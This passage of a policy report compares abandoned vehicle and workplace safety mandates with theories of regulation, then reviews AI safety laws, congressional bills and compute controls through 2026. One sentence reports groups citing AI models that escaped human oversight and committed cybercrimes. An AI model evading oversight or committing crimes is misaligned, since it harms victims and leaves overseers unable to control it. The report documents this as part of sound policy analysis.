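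V2V contradicts the simple prediction, because most carmakers wanted the mandate. A defender of the theory could probably be right that the concentrated opponents were cable and Wi-Fi companies, but this reply weakens the theory, since one can find some concentrated opponent of almost any expensive rule. Peter Schuck, a law professor whom DeLong cites, raised a related problem with Wilson's categories, which is that often nobody knows in advance who will pay and who will benefit.

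An essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's former student, concedes much of this. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) quotes his observation that industries "invariably resisted" the health, safety and environmental rules that spread in the 1970s. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman defends the theory as an explanation of how industries shape regulation once it exists. He thinks economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins or ends, which is the question that matters most for abandoned mandates.

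Peltzman also gives an example of how concentrated interests can lose. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, blocked a plan to deregulate trucking and railroads because truckers and their union had members in most districts. Four years later, as president, he made the same plan a priority because inflation had made falling prices politically valuable and the government was paying billions of dollars to keep bankrupt railroads running. Within five years the whole plan was law and the truckers' lobby had largely fallen apart.

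### How many bodies must agree

Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that a new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the existing one. A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change, such as the president or the Senate. The range of policies that can pass narrows as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their aims and more united internally.

The number of bodies that must approve a rule can mislead on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strictness of a rule runs from 0 (no rule) to 10, and each body prefers whatever is closest to its own ideal. An agency with an ideal of 8 would take any rule over none. A White House with an ideal of 4 would accept anything below 8. A third body with an ideal of 1 would accept only rules below 2, because a stricter one is further from its ideal than no rule. So only a rule below 2 can pass.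 A fourth body with an ideal of 3 would not change this, because it would accept all of those rules.

Veto players protect whatever policy is already in place. Tsebelis argues, for example, that having many veto players keeps a country's deficits at their accustomed level, whether high or low. By the same logic, veto players should make a proposed safety rule easy to block and a final rule hard to repeal.

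Most of the American cases fit this theory. The V2V and speed limiter rules were still proposals when agencies dropped them, while the final airbag rule survived an attempted repeal. The ergonomics standard was also final, but one party had just gained control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so the bodies that had to agree to cancel it wanted the same thing.

Europe's vote fits the theory less well, because the regulation would have become law by default and one would have expected it to survive. The table saw rule also fits poorly, because no outside body blocked it. The president replaced the agency's leaders, and the new ones dropped the rule.

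Ganghof (2003) warned in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that veto explanations are too easy to construct. Researchers have to decide who counts as a veto player and what each one wants, and they often infer both from the outcome they are trying to explain. For example, a study of British pension reform explained the government's concessions by treating parts of one executive as separate players. The same problem arises with V2V, because the FCC never voted on NHTSA's rule but controlled the radio band, so an analyst could count it as a veto player or leave it out.

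Ganghof still thought the approach useful and credited Tsebelis with rules for identifying the players and measuring their aims. Those rules depend on strong assumptions, including that every player gives each issue equal weight. If players care about different things, even many of them can strike a deal. Letting Wi-Fi use part of the car band in return for a mandate on the rest might have been such a deal.

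### Procedure and the fear of losing in court

By the 1980s, American agencies had to do many more analyses before issuing a rule, and judges examined their evidence closely. *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) described how this burden made agencies look for ways to avoid rulemaking. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, called the problem "ossification," according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

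In this theory, an agency that may lose in court spends years building a record for each rule, so it writes fewer rules and shifts to tools that judges are less likely to strike down. The theory also predicts that the rules the agency does issue will require little beyond what firms already do, since firms rarely sue over such rules.

Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), found this pattern at NHTSA. From 1966 to 1974 the agency mainly wrote rules, some of which forced carmakers to develop equipment they did not want to sell. After bad losses in court, it turned to recalls of defective cars, which judges supported. It issued few rules between 1987 and 2002. When it resumed rulemaking, it mostly required devices that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, and it added voluntary agreements and safety ratings.

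Backup cameras fit this theory because many cars already had them. Emergency braking also fits, because carmakers kept a voluntary promise but sued over a demanding rule. The agency had mostly stopped writing rules like the V2V one, which would have required a radio that almost no cars had, so its withdrawal of the rule fits the theory but its decision to propose it does not.

Courts never ruled on the V2V, speed limiter, table saw or filter rules. Fear of a court may still have shaped them. The speed limiter rule, for example, lacked an estimate of crash numbers, which is the sort of gap a judge would have noticed. But there is little evidence of such fear, and other causes could have produced the same caution. According to DeLong, Wilson thought that officials avoid ridicule almost as carefully as catastrophe, and OSHA got into more trouble over split toilet seats than over its important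 decisions. NHTSA would have learned much the same lesson from the seat belt interlock, which drivers hated.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, told a Senate committee in 2013 that writers on ossification most often rely on Mashaw and Harfst's 1980s study of NHTSA. If so, a claim about the whole government depends heavily on evidence from one agency. Yackee and Yackee tested the claim across many agencies and found only weak evidence of a general slowdown.

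Mashaw and Harfst reply that these counts have no baseline for how many rules an agency ought to produce, and they think the more interesting question is how agencies change their methods under pressure. This is a good reply, because a tally counts a rule that forces a new technology the same as one that describes what firms already sell. But it does not establish that courts caused the change, and Mashaw and Harfst themselves blame the quiet years partly on White House review, unenthusiastic appointees and a powerful House committee chairman, John Dingell.

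### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that nobody can predict a technology's harmful side effects while it is new, and that by the time they are clear, the economy depends on the technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage that Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes.

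A government that requires a safety technology faces a similar dilemma. The theory predicts that an early mandate will rest on poor information, so the government may choose a standard that a better one soon overtakes, and that a late mandate will face entrenched opponents, because firms and users will have planned to do without the technology.

The V2V rule came both too early, when regulators knew too little about the technology, and too late, when change had become hard. NHTSA chose DSRC in 2017, the year C-V2X emerged, and before it had good evidence on how many lives the warnings would save. By then Wi-Fi companies had spent years seeking the same band. The drunk-driving rule came too early, because nobody sells a sensor that meets the law. The reactor filter rule came too late, since the reactors were already built. But speed limiters used a mature feature of engine computers, so ignorance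 about the device cannot explain why that rule failed. Train control succeeded although the railroad network had developed for more than a century without it.

The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the tension is real but argues that experience refutes its extreme form. New technologies often create familiar hazards, such as air pollution, that regulators understand from the start. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest example of the dilemma, but the article counts it as a success, along with airliners, because designers built in several layers of protection and a few competent organizations ran the plants. The seat belt interlock fits the article's view that risks are harder to manage when they depend on how people behave.

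Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), object that people cite Collingridge's dilemma but ignore the remedies in the same book. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Utah came close to following this advice when it put radios on buses and traffic signals, because an error there cost one state some equipment. The advice is harder to follow for warnings between cars, because using two incompatible types of radio would split the network.

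### Attention after a disaster

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern about a problem rises and falls. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists five stages: a problem exists but gets little notice, the public discovers it with alarm and enthusiasm, people realize what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the issue drops out of view. In Simonpoli's (2023) summary of the argument, attention seldom lasts long enough to force real change. The political scientist John Kingdon later added that a "policy window" helps only those who have a solution ready when it opens.

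This theory predicts that after a disaster, measures an agency can finish quickly will pass and slow or expensive ones will fail. Fukushima led the NRC staff to recommend filtered vents, but the commission ordered cheaper vents first and sent the filters into a process that outlasted public concern. Train control also fits, since President Bush signed the law 34 days after the Chatsworth crash and Congress postponed the deadline once the costs were clear. But the timing of the postponement fits less well, because it came only five months after the Philadelphia derailment, when attention should still have been high.

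The theory applies to fewer than half of the cases. No disaster prompted the rules on V2V, speed limiters, table saw brakes or ergonomics, yet each reached at least a formal proposal. Backup cameras became mandatory after a few bereaved parents campaigned for them, without any single event that alarmed the whole country.

The 1985 study tested Downs's idea on federal organizations and found that their activity peaked when public concern was highest or just after. That supports the order of events but doesn't show that public concern caused the activity, because a disaster can prompt agencies and the public separately. Downs's defenders can argue that the decline in attention matters more than the peak, and the filter rule supports that argument. But the case for filters also weakened for technical reasons.

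### When firms and the regulator wait for each other

The V2V record also suggests that expecting a mandate could delay the technology it was supposed to spread. Carmakers held back until the government settled the rule and the radio band. The FCC took most of the band because carmakers had not used it, and NHTSA, as Mashaw and Harfst found, prefers to require what firms already install.

A game between two carmakers, with invented profits, shows how this might work. Each firm either installs a V2V radio now or waits. If both install it and no rule ever comes, each earns $4 million. If only one installs it, that firm loses $3 million, while its rival gains $1 million from a few extra warnings on the road. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything.

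If a rule does come, every car gets the radio. A firm that waited then earns 3 whatever its rival did, which is less than 4 because the benefits arrive later. A firm that moved early must spend 2 changing its radios to match the final standard, leaving it with 2 if both firms moved early and a loss of 2 if it moved alone. With an even chance of a rule, each expected payoff is the average of the payoffs with and without one.

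| One firm's expected profit | Rival installs now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| No rule expected: install now | 4 | −3 |
| No rule expected: wait | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of a rule: install now | 3 | −2.5 |
| Even chance of a rule: wait | 2 | 1.5 |

The prospect of a mandate makes it riskier for a firm to install the radio early instead of waiting. If no rule is expected, the firm should install the radio if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If there is an even chance of a rule, that threshold rises to 80 percent. If the chance of a rule is above 75 percent, the firm does better to wait whatever its rival does.

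Suppose the regulator also waits, and will issue the rule only after some firm has installed the radio. A firm that installs it alone triggers the rule and loses 2, while its rival earns 3. If both install it, each earns 2. Each firm therefore does better to wait whatever its rival does, even if both know exactly what the regulator will do. Neither installs the radio, the regulator never issues the rule, and each firm earns 0 instead of the 2 it would have earned if both had installed it.

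In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner published a model in which firms that would all gain from a new standard may keep the old one because each is unsure whether the others will follow. The model has no regulator, so it covers the network effect but not the wait for a rule.

The evidence that this happened with V2V is mixed. Toyota's decision to halt its plans in 2019 fits, but General Motors announced a Cadillac with V2V within weeks of NHTSA's 2014 notice, which suggests that an expected rule can also encourage a firm to move first. Carmakers also installed few radios before they had any rule to wait for, so the network effect may explain most of the delay. Backup cameras spread while their rule was pending, as the game would predict for a device that is useful even if no other car has one and is unlikely to need a costly redesign.

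A regulator could reduce waiting by promising to accept early equipment. In the game, such a promise would remove the redesign cost, which lowers the required confidence from 80 percent to 60 percent. The European regulation's compatibility condition offered something similar, and C-V2X's supporters attacked it as a way of locking in Wi-Fi.

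## AI safety laws that were vetoed, postponed or are still pending

Safety mandates for artificial intelligence are much newer than those for cars, but some have already failed or been delayed. Since 2024, California's governor has vetoed one, New York's governor has signed another only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the European Union has postponed the main duties of its AI law. Members of Congress have proposed three plans for a national regime, but none has become law.

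The American bills deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators usually define these models with a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The American threshold is usually 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion.

### California's veto and the narrower law that followed

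State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of harms such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

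The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, while much of the technology industry opposed it. In August Wiener softened the bill on industry advice, dropping a proposed state agency and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, as Bustamante recorded for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override would have needed 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than the bill had won.

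In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto because it thought the bill would have stifled innovation and put the state's lead in AI "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber (2024)).

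On the day of the veto, Newsom enlisted leading academics to help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53. His objection about size was reasonable, but it does not explain this decision, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two bills differ mostly in what they require. Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not require developers to hire auditors or be able to shut a model down, and it does not forbid them to release a dangerous one.

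Newsom could fairly reply that a badly drawn threshold does less harm in a disclosure law than in one that can block a product. But the sequence also fits the pattern at NHTSA, which had the most success when it required what firms already did, since the largest AI developers had been publishing safety plans voluntarily since 2023.

### How New York's law changed before and after signature

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then used a chapter amendment, a New York custom in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass a second one that changes it. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law, SB 53, according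 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Her opening offer copied SB 53 nearly word for word, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her as writing that she did so "on the basis of this agreement." She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. For the three months in between, New York had a strict law that everyone involved expected to be replaced before it applied. The law firms advising developers described the promised version instead of the enacted one.

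New York dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models. It based the heaviest duties on whether a developer has $500 million in revenue instead of on the cost of its computing power, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York's law still goes further than California's on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). For example, developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

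The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's financial regulator can then write further rules. The act's eventual strength therefore depends partly on an office that has not yet acted.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more than frontier models. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI inside products such as medical devices. Firms that sell these systems must manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products.

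Lawmakers wrote the EU AI Act's duties in general terms and left the details to Europe's standards bodies. If a firm follows an approved standard, regulators presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. Firms could still have complied by showing directly that they met the general duties, but they would not have known in advance whether a regulator would agree.

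In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the duties. They would begin once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, or on set final dates at the latest. Lawmakers instead set fixed dates of December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the first duties would have begun.

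The missing standards made the delay easy to justify but did not strictly require it. The Commission could have tried to write its own specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late. The Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models began on time in August 2025 without finished standards, with the help of a code of practice that independent experts had drafted in less than a year. The code was easier to write because it dealt with a few dozen firms, while the standards had to work for thousands of products.

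Lawmakers were probably right to prefer fixed dates. Firms supply many of the experts who write European standards, so if the obligations had taken effect only once the standards were ready, the industry could have delayed them by working slowly. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firmly expected | Both chambers had passed it | Both chambers had passed it | A law in force for two years, with dates |
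| Who stopped or changed it | The governor | The governor, in talks with legislators | EU lawmakers |
| Stage | Awaiting signature | Signature, on conditions | Six days before the first compliance date |
| Outcome | Collapsed | Weakened | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| What replaced it | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | An amended act, from January 2027 | The same main duties, with later dates |

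The European duties were by far the most firmly expected, and firms that had prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. Firms that waited did better, which gives all firms a reason to delay preparing for December 2027.

### The three proposals in Congress

No federal statute lets the government require tests of a frontier model, but the government already influences releases. In 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely after the Trump administration gave what Axios called "the green light," according to the Center for American Progress. President Trump's executive order makes such reviews voluntary. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute, because firms need to know the rules in advance. A president can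 also end an informal practice far more easily than a final rule.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three proposed laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
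| Status | Revised version of a July bill | New in December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release | Government-set standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Hashim and colleagues considered it the strongest of the three, but thought its biggest problem was the 18-month wait before most of its measures begin. The wait also creates a political risk. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most duties would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Congress could then use the Congressional Review Act to overturn any rule the regulator had issued after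 about August 2028. However, the government's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

None of the three is yet an expected mandate, because each is still a bill or a draft. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any unfinished bill lapses in early January, so its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers but will still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

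A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so they may face a deadline even though no statute sets one.

### Attempts to override state laws

Developers would prefer one national rule to several state ones, and their allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

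The next attempt to override state laws offered federal safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's duties closely followed those of California and New York. States would mainly have lost the freedom to go further. Some conservatives disliked this as much as safety groups did, and Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

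When the draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, it had three sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), and its override of state law was narrower. It would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identified the targeted state laws as SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)).

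By December all three proposals left stronger state laws alone. Trahan's revised bill had lost its formal Republican support, although she was still talking to Obernolte. Dropping its override of state laws may have satisfied one side and lost the other, but the bill had changed in other ways too. The SAFE AI Act has no override and still has a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. She said she wanted to leave room for her state's own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

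Federal agencies' record of finishing rules late is a good argument against a federal override of state AI safety laws. Congress could cancel state duties on the day it passed a law, while an agency took years to finish the federal rules meant to replace them. Until then, firms would have fewer binding duties than before. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the federal rules take effect.

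The case for a single standard is also weaker for AI safety laws than it was for car radios, which are useful only if they match. Different reporting forms in two states only raise the cost of compliance, and New York reduced that cost by copying much of California's text.

### How far the comparison with V2V goes

The main similarity between AI rules and the V2V mandate is that both depend on unfinished work. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist." NHTSA had the same problem in 2017, when it proposed requiring V2V radios but could not yet test the warnings.

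The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including one on licensing the private verifiers. OSHA usually takes much longer to write a rule, though most of its rules are broader than these would have been. If the licensing rule had come late, the largest developers would have had no licensed verifier to hire.

The verifiers would also have had to apply a vague test. A developer's safeguards would have been acceptable if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this test would pass a model worth $100 billion to the public even if it had a one in ten chance of causing $500 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Few people would call that model safe, and nobody can yet estimate a model's expected benefits or catastrophic risk with much confidence.

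Compute thresholds carry the same risk that sank DSRC, because a rule written around one technical measure can soon be out of date. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, a law that starts at 10²⁶ operations will miss those models, as Newsom warned. The July bill let the regulator raise its thresholds, but Congress would have had to amend the law to lower them. A regulator that could also lower them would keep up better, but smaller firms couldn't be sure of staying exempt.

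The biggest difference from V2V radios is that AI safety rules do not need a network effect, so the first developer to comply protects the public straight away. If five developers each create the same risk and a rule makes four of them safe, it removes four fifths of the total risk, whereas V2V radios in four fifths of cars would cover only 64 percent of encounters.

A cautious firm can still lose its place in the market if its rivals do not follow, so the most careful firms have a reason to want a rule for everyone. Large trucking fleets were in much the same position when they petitioned for speed limiters. Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But industry support did not save the speed limiter rule or the V2V rule, and firms that ask for regulation also try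 to shape it. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

The rules would cover very few firms. In the July FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duties applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. With so few firms, violations would be easier to find, and regulators would not have to persuade thousands of independent operators like the truck drivers who filed large numbers of comments against the speed limiter proposal. Each firm would also have a lot at stake and could afford to fight the rules.

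AI models are also already on sale, whereas almost no American car had a V2V radio. Regulators can test the models directly instead of predicting how a device might work in 2051, and they have incidents to study. The groups that wrote to the Senate cited models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes in the summer of 2026. But NHTSA knew roughly what a car would look like when its rule took effect, while AI developers release new models every few months, so a rule that takes 18 months to begin will apply to models released after it was written.

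### What earlier technologies might teach

Supporters of early regulation usually point to social media. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener said of SB 1047, and Schiff listed social media and foreign interference online among Congress's failures. But Congress did legislate early for the internet. In 1996, years before the big social networks existed, it protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and it has barely changed that law since. Early laws can therefore be hard to correct too. That is a good reason to review AI laws on a fixed schedule, but not to go without them, because developers are already making choices that will be hard to undo.

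Others conclude that governments should avoid writing technical detail into law while a technology is young. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the July FRONTIER Act for licensing private verifiers to judge each developer's safety plan "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law." V2V supports this view, because a rule written entirely around DSRC was no longer viable once C-V2X arrived. The strongest evidence against it comes from Europe, where the AI Act left the details to others, as King recommends, and lawmakers postponed the duties when the details did not arrive. Leaving standards open makes a government less likely to choose the wrong one but more likely to have none when the deadline comes. A regulator could limit both risks by setting a simple interim test that applies until a better one is ready.

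The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also trusted private verifiers. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) described them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator." Before 2008, however, private credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage bonds while collecting fees from the banks that issued them. A developer that hires its own verifier creates the same conflict of interest. The July bill tried to manage this by having GAO report each year on the verifiers' independence, and the SAFE AI Act would avoid it by using government evaluators. Those evaluators would depend on annual budgets, though, and NHTSA lost nearly a third of its staff in about two years.

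The FAQ based its enforcement model on the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy, under which states help enforce national rules. Opponents of an override can also cite the Clean Air Act, which lets any state set stricter limits for factories and power plants. For new cars, only California can set stricter limits, and it needs federal permission to do so. Other states can then adopt California's limits. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three of those permissions. Under the December bills, states could regulate AI developers much as they regulate factories, without federal permission.

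## Rules on computing power that were withdrawn or replaced

Governments can also regulate AI through the chips that train and run it. Since 2023 the United States has tried to make developers report their largest training runs, to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers, and to limit how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The two reporting rules were unfinished when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration dropped the chip limits two days before exporters had to comply. A fourth rule, on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries, took effect on November 19, 2026.

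### Why regulators count computation

Developers of the largest models need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that use a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this makes computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A government can detect such a data center, measure how much computing it does and keep a buyer from getting the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because anyone who has a copy can make another. A few firms also dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government with influence over them can reach nearly every large developer.

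The usual American compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, equates 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second with about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is roughly 754 trillion a second for each chip. At that speed, one chip would take about 1.5 million days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| H100 chips | Days at full speed | Days at half speed |
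|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 154 | 307 |
| 25,000 | 61 | 123 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 31 |

Half speed is closer to practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run costs about $104 million at 10²⁶ operations and about $10 million at 10²⁵, the European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on one run at the time, but many had spent $10 million, so Clark expected the European threshold to cover more companies than regulators had anticipated.

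### The duty to report large training runs

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to describe their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. Such a cluster would contain about 133,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

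The president relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to tell BIS each quarter about any large training run or computing cluster they planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days.

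BIS thought the thresholds applied to at most 15 companies and possibly none. It estimated that complying would take all of them together 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, about 1 percent of Clark's figure for the cost of a single training run.

The reporting rule was not finalized, despite its low cost. It was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Commerce could have finished it because the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the White House was no longer asking for it.

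Trump's order of June 2026 made reporting voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also replaced the compute threshold with a classified test of a model's abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefense. The Service warned that the voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

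### The plan for cloud companies to check foreign customers

A foreign developer can rent chips from a cloud company instead of buying them. Biden's order therefore told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a model large enough to help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own definition, the threshold was again more than 10²⁶ operations. Foreign firms that resold American cloud services would also have had to verify their customers' identities.

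Commerce published the proposal in January 2024. It combined the AI reports with general identity checks on foreign customers, which Trump had ordered in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term. His order gave Commerce 180 days to propose the checks, but the department took three years.

The order that had called for the AI reports was revoked in January 2025, but Trump's 2021 order still called for the identity checks. Cloud companies had no duty to do either, though, because the proposal was not final.

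### The AI Diffusion Rule

Since October 2022, BIS had used export controls, which require a license to send a product abroad, mainly to keep advanced AI chips from China. On January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office, it published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the text of those exceptions. Companies based in a short list of allied countries could buy chips after signing a certificate. Customers in most other countries could buy a limited amount each year without a license. BIS measured this amount in "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits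 in each number it processes. An H100 scores roughly 12,000 to 16,000 depending on the version, so the yearly allowance of 26.9 million came to about 1,700 to 2,200 chips. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it identified by the amount of computation used to train them.

The rule took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and some security requirements for data centers were not due until January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that the delay would let companies study the rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the new administration almost four months to stop the rule.

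Chip companies and American allies protested the rule on artificial intelligence diffusion. On May 13, BIS announced that it would repeal and replace the rule and that its officials would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

BIS then left the AI Diffusion Rule in its regulations for 18 months. The planned replacement was an ordinary proposed rule on sharing AI technology with trusted partners, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts noted that the replacement had already missed its August 2025 target date. Meanwhile, exporters could not be sure whether parts of the old rule that restated earlier guidance still applied.

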